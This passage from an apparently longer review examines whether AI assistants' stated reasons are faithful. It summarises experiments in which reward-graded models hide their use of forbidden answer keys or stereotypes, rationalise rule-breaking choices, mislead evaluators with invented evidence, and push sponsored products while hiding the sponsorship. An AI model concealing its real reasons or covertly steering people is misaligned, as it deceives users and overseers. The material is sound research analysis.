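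Neither finding transfers easily to stated reasons. An assistant can tell every customer "it best fits your needs", so it has no story to keep consistent. An instruction to be accurate wouldn't obviously forbid the sentence either, since the laptop does fit the customer's needs. Refusing to argue for a conspiracy theory depends on recognising that the theory is false, and the assistant may have no comparable way to recognise a false account of its own choice.

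A more general hope is that a model trained to be truthful where people can check will also be truthful where they can't, because consistent honesty might be simpler to learn than honesty in some places and reassurance in others. This is a reasonable guess about how training generalises. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that nothing in the ratings guarantees it, but does not claim that it is wrong.

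Even experts can trust bad explanations, though they should be more likely than other readers to detect them. MIT Technology Review reports a study, led by researchers at Microsoft, of tools that use charts to show which features a model relied on. Eleven AI professionals at the company used the tools on a model trained with income data from the 1994 US census. The tools helped some of them spot missing data, but participants also misread the charts, trusted them too much, and became more willing to deploy the model even when something seemed wrong to them. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense.

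A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Harmanpreet Kaur, one of the researchers, was surprised that the experts made up stories on the system's behalf to explain oddities in the data. The main study was very small, and the tools it tested predate today's chatbots. But it suggests that technical training won't keep a judge from being misled if they read explanations without testing them.

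Raters who are experts on the subject can still miss a false reason. A laptop reviewer would notice if the assistant overstated the battery life, so their ratings would discourage hallucinations. But the reviewer would find nothing wrong with "it best fits your needs", and might rate it higher than the student would because they know the laptop is good. To catch the false reason, a rater has to know how the assistant behaves without the sponsorship line, and someone who knows nothing about laptops could find that out by running the test.

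Reputation is a better candidate for raising p because it pools many people's observations. One customer can't discover the sponsor's influence, but a journalist or a research group could send the assistant the same request hundreds of times, for sponsored and unsponsored brands, and publish the pattern. Transluce's report on o3's imaginary laptop was a check of this kind. A single exposure can do a company more harm than many reassuring answers did it good, so a company that expects exposure has a reason to train its assistant to tell the truth.

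But readers judge a source's reputation by the same impressions they use to judge single answers. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. One strategy is to test a source on matters one can check, then trust it on the rest. An assistant that is reliable about weights and battery life would pass this test, and customers would then trust its reasons too, without having checked them. Among the participants who discussed conspiracy theories, it was the misled ones who came away trusting AI more.

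Damage to a company's reputation also doesn't undo the effect of the ratings on the model. The shop that wrote the sponsorship line, the developer that trained the model and the raters who liked its answers may be unconnected. If a newspaper exposes the shop, the shop can delete the line, but the model will go on giving reassuring reasons to the customers of every other business that uses it.

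## Experiments on training models whose explanations are graded

The payoff comparison predicts that a model will learn to leave out a factor if mentioning it lowers the grade. Testing this requires a factor that researchers can remove from the input, a grader whose score changes when an explanation mentions that factor, and a comparison of the model with and without the grading. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) built two tasks that meet these conditions in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, the most direct test of the prediction.

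### A forbidden answer key

In the first task, Math Book, a model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to answer. It also includes the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The model writes out its reasoning and then picks an option.

In the second task, BiasQA, the model completes a sentence with a male or female pronoun. In one example, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing good things about "___ service and products". The prompt tells the model not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

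Both tasks allow a counterfactual test. The researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or replaced "toolmaker" with a neutral word like "person", and asked the model again. If the model gets more problems right with the solution, or gives more stereotyped answers with the occupation, it is using what the prompt told it not to use. A larger model then read the explanations to measure the acknowledgement rate. On a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the larger model was right 95% of the time for Math Book but only 79% for BiasQA, where it tended to count admissions that weren't there.

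The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Two publicly available reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, graded its responses. Ferreira and colleagues first checked how the larger reward model scored responses that admitted using the solutions. For each of 200 problems, they had another model write a correct response with such an admission, a correct response that didn't mention the solutions, and a wrong response that didn't mention them either. On average, the correct responses scored higher without the admission than with it.

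When the researchers removed the instruction not to use the solutions, admitting to using them no longer lowered the score. So the reward model had penalised the admission because it revealed a broken rule, and had no general bias against candour. The experiment doesn't show how a reward model would score an honest answer from the shopping assistant, because that assistant's instructions tell it to favour the sponsor. Admitting this would be awkward for the shop but wouldn't reveal a broken rule.

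### Choosing the best of sixteen

The researchers first used the reward models only to pick the highest-scoring of 16 responses, without any training. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with the larger reward model:

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Math Book:** correct, with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Correct, without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Explanations that acknowledge the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
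| **BiasQA:** stereotyped, with the occupation | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Stereotyped, without the occupation | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Explanations that acknowledge the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In the Math Book experiment, selection raises accuracy by 18 points when the solution is available, and by more when it isn't, from 56.4% to 78.6%. The advantage from having the solution therefore shrinks from 18.8 points to 15.0. A reward model that can recognise good algebra will pick out correct answers wherever they come from, which explains at least part of the gain. The acknowledgement rate falls with selection, but with 254 test problems the fall amounts to two or three responses, about as much as repeated runs vary. The safer reading is that the model almost never acknowledged using the solution, with or without selection.

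BiasQA is better evidence. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers by almost 16 points when the sentence mentioned an occupation, but barely changed it otherwise. The occupation's effect grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while acknowledgements rose by only 7 points.

Even so, 30.3% of the selected explanations acknowledged a stereotype, more than the 20.9 points that the occupation added. Those totals alone can't show that the model was under-reporting, since it may have mentioned stereotypes in answers they didn't affect and left them out of answers they did. Detecting under-reporting requires checking individual answers, which the researchers did most carefully for models they had trained.

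### Training on the reward model's choices

For the training experiment, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and kept the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. They then trained Llama directly on these pairs to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model's scores replaced human ratings.

The Math Book results are more convincing after training than with best-of-16 selection. The researchers had each model write one response by always taking the most probable token. Training raised accuracy only when the solution was in the prompt, from 74.8% to 78.2% with the smaller reward model and to 81.6% with the larger. Without the solution, accuracy stayed within about a point of the original 56.7%. Acknowledgements of the solution also rose, from 1.6% to a little over 4%, but the solution now added 23 or 24 points to accuracy.

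The researchers counted an individual explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the forbidden factor and the answer was correct (or stereotyped) only when that factor was present. In Math Book, 24.8% of explanations were unfaithful before training, and 25.7% or 27.2% afterwards, depending on the reward model. So most of the problem existed before the experiment, but Meta had already put the model, Llama 3.1 8B, through preference training.

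The measure also picks up some noise. Supplying the correct solution raised overall accuracy by 18.1 points, but 24.8% of problems went from wrong to right without the model acknowledging the solution. At least 6.7% must therefore have gone from right to wrong. A correct solution is unlikely to have misled the model that often, so some answers probably changed just because the prompt did. The researchers could have measured how many by also testing an irrelevant edit to the prompt.

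The choice of reward model made a large difference on BiasQA. When the researchers took the majority answer from 16 responses, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 14.1% to 25.0% after training with the larger reward model, but fell to 9.8% with the smaller one. So grading explanations by how they read doesn't always make them less faithful, because the effect depends on what the grader rewards.

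### Showing the grader what caused the answer

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model the result of the counterfactual test. For each response, they run the prompt again without the forbidden factor. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response before the reward model scores it. In Math Book, the sentence is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A response that used the solution then gets the lower score given to an admission, whether or not the model admitted anything.

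The researchers tried two versions. The broad version adds the sentence whenever the answer changes. The narrow version adds it only when the answer is correct (or stereotyped) with the factor present but not with it absent. This leaves out many random changes, but it requires the researchers to know which answer the factor points to.

With best-of-16 selection and the larger reward model, the narrow version removed 41% of the remaining advantage from the Math Book solution and 71% of the occupation's effect in BiasQA. The broad version removed only 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from the information about causes, not the wording.

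The remedy also helped in training, though mostly in BiasQA. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, using the majority answer from 16 responses:

| | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model | 34.0 | 9.8 |
| Smaller reward model, narrow remedy | 31.6 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Larger reward model, narrow remedy | 32.5 | 11.7 |

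In Math Book, even the remedied models were less faithful than the model before training, and the trained models differed little from one another compared with the variation between runs.

An explanation can become faithful by this measure if the model either admits that it used the factor or stops using it. The remedy mainly encourages the model to stop using it, because it adds the same sentence to responses whether or not they admit the factor's use. This removes the reward for silence without giving admission an advantage. In the best-of-16 experiment, the narrow version barely changed the acknowledgement rates, but preference training with the larger reward model increased acknowledgements in BiasQA.

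A developer could delete the sponsorship line from the shopping assistant's instructions, see whether the recommendation changes, and give the result to the reward model. If the reward model penalised sponsored recommendations, the assistant would learn to ignore the sponsor. For the assistant to keep following the shop's instructions and admit it, the reward model would have to score the admission highly. The developer would also have to know which line to delete. Ferreira and colleagues call the need for good counterfactual examples a core challenge, because the factor that matters may be subtle or hard to find.

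### Models that argue their way around a rule

A model can also learn to produce bad reasons when nobody grades them. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B to favor particular decisions, then gave them rules that required the opposite.

The researchers rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests. Each of the other four learned to recommend the risky option, the safe option, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff. All five wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the reward depended only on the decision and a penalty for using the wrong format. They then tested each version with a prompt containing a "constitution", a list of principles that conflicted with its training. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs received principles that favoured long-term benefit.

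As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less often and increasingly argued that their choices were consistent with it. One took an immediate payoff and played down the value of waiting by writing, "I may not even need it in a year". Another reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a psychology term for reasoning towards a conclusion someone already wants. Here the reasoning supported a tendency the model had learned in training, so the comparison doesn't require the model to have desires. A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated), and the scores rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples from one setting, matching the larger model's score exactly in 27 cases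 and coming within a point of it in 46.

The main prompt made this behaviour more likely by asking the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles. This put the model in a similar situation to those of Tetlock's participants who took a position first and then mostly defended it. The models complied more often when the researchers told them only to follow the constitution. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less steadily.

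Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary. All of their training data conflicted with the later rules, and they doubt that a leading AI company would train a model this way. They ask whether a dataset with 5% bad responses would have a proportionally smaller effect or none.

### Faithful reasoning that misleads

Howe and Carroll treat motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as separate problems, because motivated reasoning is a fault in the reasoning itself, not in the model's account of it. A model could reason in a biased way and still record every step accurately.

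Suppose the shopping assistant compares the two laptops before choosing. It calls the sponsored laptop's extra hour of battery life essential for a student and the other's better screen a luxury, then recommends the sponsored one. If this comparison led to the choice, the explanation would pass a counterfactual test of its claim about the battery, because removing the extra hour would change the recommendation.

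But suppose the assistant would have called the screen essential if the sponsored laptop had been the one with the better screen. The student would then be wrong to think the assistant had applied a standard and found that one laptop met it better. Testing the battery alone wouldn't reveal this. A tester would have to move the sponsorship to the other laptop and see whether the assistant changed its standards to match.

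This explanation is faithful in the sense that it records the steps correctly, but it leaves out what influenced them, so it is incomplete if an explanation must name the factors that produced the decision. Howe and Carroll didn't test whether the written reasoning produced their models' choices. They think their tasks could be done without it, so some of the text may have been rationalisation. Either way, such reasoning can lead an automated monitor to approve answers that break the rules.

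### An influential result and its critics

Both studies followed an experiment that many people took as proof that preference training teaches models to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One of their reward models came from votes by people comparing chatbots on a public website. After the training, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to judge whether an answer was right.

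Training with that reward model barely improved the answers, but evaluators approved of them 9.4 percentage points more often. They accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. For computer programs, the share of wrong ones they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The model had invented evidence before training too, but its inventions became more convincing and its arguments more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

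Wen and colleagues stressed that they had used ordinary methods and hadn't tried to make a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them off after a few hundred. When the critics checked the questions with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% of them as impossible to answer from the shortened stories. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. When the critics reran the training, the model ended up answering with the same letter almost every time.

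A later run of the training used a newer model, complete stories for both the model and the reward model, and step-by-step reasoning. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When another run brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, although accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They counted a model as exploiting the reward only if its accuracy fell while its reward rose, which would miss a model that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic because people often can't check everything. Still, it is no longer reasonable to cite the 2024 figures as the normal effect of preference training.

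The critique also supports part of the original concern. Training made the answers more accurate when the reward model could compare them with the story. Otherwise, it had little to reward except how the argument sounded. A developer can fix this by supplying the story, but no text contains the reason a model made a choice. A grader judging explanations of those choices therefore normally can't make that comparison, which is the condition Chandna and colleagues called a bug. The analogy is imperfect because Wen's models were arguing that an answer was right, not describing how they had reached it.

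### Null results and larger models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is closer to the shopping example. It reports that training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, 48% higher than before. In a marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. "It best fits your needs" is a fair example of paltering if the sponsor determined the choice. But the paper measured misleading language in general, not whether the model gave its real reasons.

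*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no such effect in models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It examined how often models "fake" compliance with a harmful request by giving an answer that looks harmful but is too flawed to be useful. Versions with preference training did this slightly less often than versions without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.44). The comparison included only a handful of models, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. Faking an answer to a dangerous question is also different from giving a false reason for a decision. But the result counts against the idea that preference training makes models more deceptive in every respect.

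Grading only the final answer doesn't seem to make explanations more honest either. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites work in which this kind of training made a model exploit a misleading clue more often without making it mention the clue more often. The review uses the term "faithfulness bias" for reward models' tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

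*Why2Speak* (2026) describes an attempt to reward faithfulness directly. The researchers tested whether a model's decision depended on its written reasoning, and rewarded the model when it did. This made no measurable difference compared with rewarding accuracy alone, possibly because the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever the text said.

The same study found that three training runs with the same reward, differing only in their random starting points, varied more than runs with different rewards did. This weakens much of the evidence here, because a difference of two or three percentage points between trained models could easily be chance. Howe and Carroll trained each of their models once, while Ferreira and colleagues repeated their experiments three times. The larger BiasQA effects and the consistent direction of Howe and Carroll's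 results across five settings are harder to dismiss.

### From small models to deployed assistants

Ferreira and colleagues gave a model the solution to a problem and forbade it to look. This setup was artificial, but it let them change one thing and see its effect. Other developers had built the reward models for general use, so the experiments can show that ordinary grading sometimes favours explanations that leave out a factor that mattered, and that training can make a model rely more on that factor without a matching increase in how often its explanations mention it.

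These experiments can't show how often this happens in a deployed assistant. The researchers put a useful forbidden clue in every Math Book problem, whereas the sponsor decides only some of the shop's recommendations. Reward models also differ, as the BiasQA results showed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of them become less reliable with unfamiliar kinds of questions. A grader that penalises admissions about an answer key might treat admissions about a sponsor differently.

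The effect of model size is also hard to predict. A more capable model might be better at obeying the instruction not to look at the solution, which would leave it with nothing to hide, but it might also be better at working out what a grader will reward. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 3 billion parameters, but comparing models of 3 and 8 billion parameters reveals little about the much larger models that companies sell.

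The source of the feedback may matter as much as the size of the model. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from ordinary users, and say that training on users' feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. A developer can give annotators more time, the hidden instructions and the results of counterfactual tests, none of which a user has when clicking thumbs-up on an answer.

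A more informative experiment would use a large commercial model and compare versions saved before and after preference training. It would test a factor that the model is allowed to use but that customers might dislike, such as sponsorship, and would repeat the training several times. The developers of such models are best placed to run it, because outsiders can rarely access the earlier versions.

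## When the assistant also has something to sell

Human advisers often earn a commission on what they recommend. Economists have studied how commissions affect their advice, and researchers have recently begun similar experiments on chatbots.

### Advisers who know their commission

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client, and paid them a commission that depended on their recommendation. Advisers who learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards.

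The commission gave every adviser a motive to mislead the client, so the researchers attribute the difference to self-deception. An adviser who knows which investment pays a commission can come to see it as the better one while evaluating it, then recommend it and still feel honest. This is harder for an adviser who formed an opinion before learning about the commission. The researchers also found limits to this self-deception.

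The shopping assistant is like the adviser who knew beforehand, because it processes the sponsorship line before the student's question. But the explanation for the human result depends on people's wish to think of themselves as ethical, so it gives little reason to expect the order to matter in the same way for a model.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to better deceive others. In the main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, with a financial incentive to answer truthfully.

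People who expected to persuade someone put their chance at 62.0% on average, while the comparison group put theirs at 57.8%. That difference stops being statistically significant if one unusually pessimistic person is left out of the comparison group. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The extra confidence also helped the persuaders convince interviewers. The researchers gave the persuaders partly random feedback on their results, which made some more confident than others for reasons unrelated to ability. Each additional percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.3 points. When the interviewers had taken a short lesson in detecting lies, confidence had no measurable benefit. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overrate themselves when they expect to persuade others, and that they look for information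 in ways that bring more flattering feedback.

A salesperson can therefore believe a biased pitch, and believing it makes the pitch more convincing. But these experiments were about people's opinions of themselves, not of a product they were selling.

### Persuading readers to choose a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much a chatbot with a commercial instruction can change what people choose. Across two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers registered their predictions in advance.

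The software chose a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books were no better than the others and no better suited to the readers. Someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. In the mildest version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but gave every book its neutral catalogue description. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and another told the chatbot to hide its intention.

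| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked participants which books the system had favoured. The detection score was the share of their answers that were correct, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

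Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of sponsored choices, but instructing the chatbot to persuade users more than doubled it. The five models did not differ significantly in any condition.

Labels and a warning lowered the share from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have made the connection and wanted the book anyway. Telling the chatbot to hide its intention reduced choices of sponsored books by about a third, but it also made the influence harder to notice. Only 14.6% of those participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly.

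Afterwards, participants could exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but it can't have been very strong, because most people in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. A student about to spend $900 has more reason to question the advice than these participants did.

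### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

The researchers also examined how the chatbots made their case. Three language models labelled the techniques in each book description, and the researchers counted a technique only if all three agreed. They then compared sponsored and unsponsored books within each conversation. These are the results for chatbots that persuaded without labels or concealment:

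| Technique | Difference between sponsored and other books, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | +65 |
| Plausible praise that the catalogue couldn't confirm | +43 |
| Popularity as a reason to read it | +33 |
| Praise that the catalogue showed to be false | +3 |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 |

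The chatbots rarely inflated a rating or invented an award. Much more often, they praised a book's critical reception or cultural importance in ways the catalogue could neither support nor contradict. Some of that praise may have been accurate, since the chatbots could have learned about well-known books in training. So the 3-point difference is a minimum for how much they made up.

The techniques most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book concerned how the assistant described the rival books. When the assistant gave caveats about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one, the conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than an otherwise similar conversation that treated all the books alike. The corresponding figure was 19 points for thin descriptions of rivals and 12 points for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes.

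The evidence does not establish Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots persuaded readers more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. The chatbots chose their own techniques, so something about a conversation could have both led the chatbot to add more caveats about the alternatives and made the reader easier to persuade. The chatbots also praised the sponsored books lavishly in almost every conversation, which left too little variation to measure the effect of praise.

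The shopping assistant told the student something close to "This book suits your tastes." The chatbots made this kind of claim 65 points more often for sponsored books, but the software had assigned sponsorship at random, so those books can't have suited readers better on average. Any one of these claims could be right, since a reader who asks for slow mysteries may well get one. But whether the chatbot mentioned the fit depended heavily on whether the book was sponsored.

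The caveats can mislead in a similar way. If the shopping assistant mentions the unsponsored laptop's noisy fan but not the sponsored one's poor keyboard, the student can confirm that the fan is noisy and still get a distorted comparison.

### Sponsors the assistant doesn't mention

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade people, so the experiment shows what these models can do when a seller asks them to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and a milder instruction, which suggested but did not require that they prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission.

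In the first experiment, the assistant had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. They did so more often when the customer's message implied that he or she was well off (64.1% on average) than when it implied the opposite (48.6%).

To separate the customer's interests from the company's, the researchers told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the company would earn. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

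P(recommends sponsored flight) = σ(α + β × (c_other − c_sponsored) / w + γ × r × c_sponsored)

Here c is the price of a flight, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The first fraction is negative because the sponsored flight costs more, and it is further from zero for poorer customers. A large β therefore means a model recommends the sponsored flight less often when the customer can't easily afford it, and a large γ means it recommends that flight more often when the commission is higher. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

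In the second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The assistants often mentioned the sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The next table shows results for four of the newer models, with ranges covering different kinds of customers and, for some models, different amounts of reasoning.

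| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Of these four, Claude favoured the sponsor least and was the least likely to mention it, while Grok favoured the sponsor most and mentioned it most often. So a model that mostly protects the customer's interests may still not tell the customer that other interests are involved. A customer might want to know that the booking company had asked Claude to favour the sponsor, even if Claude arguably had less bias to disclose.

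Wu and colleagues found no false statements about flight prices, durations or stopovers in any of the models' responses. The models left out the price in 21% of cases on average, mostly because a few older or weaker ones did so very often.

The 65% figure measures how often models failed to volunteer the sponsorship. The customers in the experiment never asked why the assistant had mentioned another flight, so its silence wasn't a false answer. Some of the silent models might have told the truth if asked. Wu and colleagues also give conflicting figures for a few models. For example, they put Gemini 3 Pro's rate of recommending the expensive flight to disadvantaged customers at 27% in one place and 0% in another.

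### A replication, and what a customer can ask for

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The main results held up. The open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53%. When the models brought up the sponsored alternative unasked, the open models didn't mention the sponsorship in 72% of cases, and the OpenAI models in 69%.

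Maier and colleagues' main criticism is that nobody could reproduce the study reliably from its written description. In their first attempt, the models seemed to recommend the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, because the language model judging the responses reached its token limit before giving a verdict. They also found that assistants left out the sponsorship in just 3% of cases, but the judge had read the assistants' private reasoning, which contained the words "Sponsoring Partners", and counted this as telling the customer.

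The results also depended heavily on which model judged the responses. GPT-4o, the original study's judge, labelled 33% of 1,000 responses as concealing a sponsorship, while an open model labelled only 5% of the same responses that way. Both figures include responses that never mentioned the sponsored flight. The two judges agreed only slightly more often than chance. They might disagree, for instance, about whether "one of our partner airlines" tells a customer that money is involved. Since there are no human judgements to compare them with, the 65% in the original study is best read as one judge's estimate.

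One apparent success of the replication is doubtful. Maier and colleagues report that the α in the formula is 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the original 0.86. Their 0.81 is an input to σ and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The original values are probably already probabilities, because they all lie between 0 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Opus has 0.00, which would mean a 50% chance if it were an input to σ. If so, the comparison is between 69% and 86%.

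The replication also tested sentences that customers could add to their requests. The most effective sentence asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the other two. Despite the paper's title, the table may have contributed little, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the rate to 2.4% in the open models.

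A third request was to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines. This reduced the rate to 3.7% in the open models and 1.5% in the OpenAI models. Because the request doesn't specify choosing by price, it would be more useful to someone buying a laptop. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1% in the open models.

These requests changed the recommendation, but the researchers didn't test whether they made the assistant more open about its reasons. The student could still use such a request to run a rough version of the counterfactual test. She could ask for a laptop recommendation in several fresh conversations, then ask several more times with an added request to ignore any instruction to favour a brand. If the sponsored laptop mostly disappeared from the second set of answers, she would have good grounds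 to suspect that such an instruction had influenced the first set, though the added wording could itself have changed the answers somewhat.

Customers in trouble are less likely to run such a test. Wu and colleagues also had assistants advise people with serious money problems while promoting payday lenders, which charge high interest on short loans. Of the ten models in the results, all except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 conversations. Maier and colleagues counted these suggestions by searching for keywords, which would also have counted warnings against payday loans. They estimated that this affected fewer than 2% of responses, but they checked only 30, too few to support such a low figure.

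### Steering through the questions an assistant asks

A sponsor can also influence advice before the assistant has a recommendation to explain. In Li (2026), *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, one model asks a simulated shopper a question about his preferences, and a separate recommender uses his answer to pick a product. The recommender has no information about which product has a sponsor.

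In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but the sponsored pair is more comfortable and its rival is much better in another respect. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper truthfully says comfort, and the assistant picks the sponsored pair. But if the shopper cares most about the rival's strength, which the question left out, he ends up with the wrong headphones.

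Li tested 40 cases. With a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The share did not change when Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from selling that product but that the questioner should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's advantage and leave out the rival's.

If the shopper then asked why, "You said comfort mattered more" would faithfully describe how the recommender chose. A language model judging 20 of these conversations found every recommendation consistent with the visible evidence, although in five of them another choice would have been noticeably better for the shopper. When asked separately about the questions, the judge identified them as one-sided. The test was small and artificial, with invented preferences and no human shoppers, and the effect appeared only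 when Li explicitly asked for it. It still shows that an explanation can be faithful to the final step while the bias enters earlier.

### Advertising in the main assistants

The largest assistants now carry advertising. In 2024, Tang, Sun and colleagues noted in *GenAI Advertising* that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was showing advertisements and that the company's terms of service permitted them in conversations. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Salvi and colleagues point out that it had previously described advertising in chat as a "last resort".

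*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended ChatGPT's advertising to 31 European markets in August 2026. It cites research finding that ads were most likely to appear when people asked for product recommendations, in 10% to 14% of sessions. Commercial agreements can also affect which sources an assistant draws on. OpenAI and Google, for instance, both have deals for real-time access to Reddit posts.

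The shopping assistant's problem arises when the model that writes the recommendation receives a commercial instruction, as it did in the experiments. An advertisement can appear beside an answer without changing it, so advertising in ChatGPT or Google Search is not evidence that either one secretly favours advertisers.

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined what these products recommend. They took 117 shopping questions that people had asked chatbots and put each one three times to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, without logging in. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick right now", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

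ChatGPT's preferences were unstable, however. When the researchers repeated a question, on average only about 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. If each answer named five products, the two would share one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products. The measured overlap was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews.

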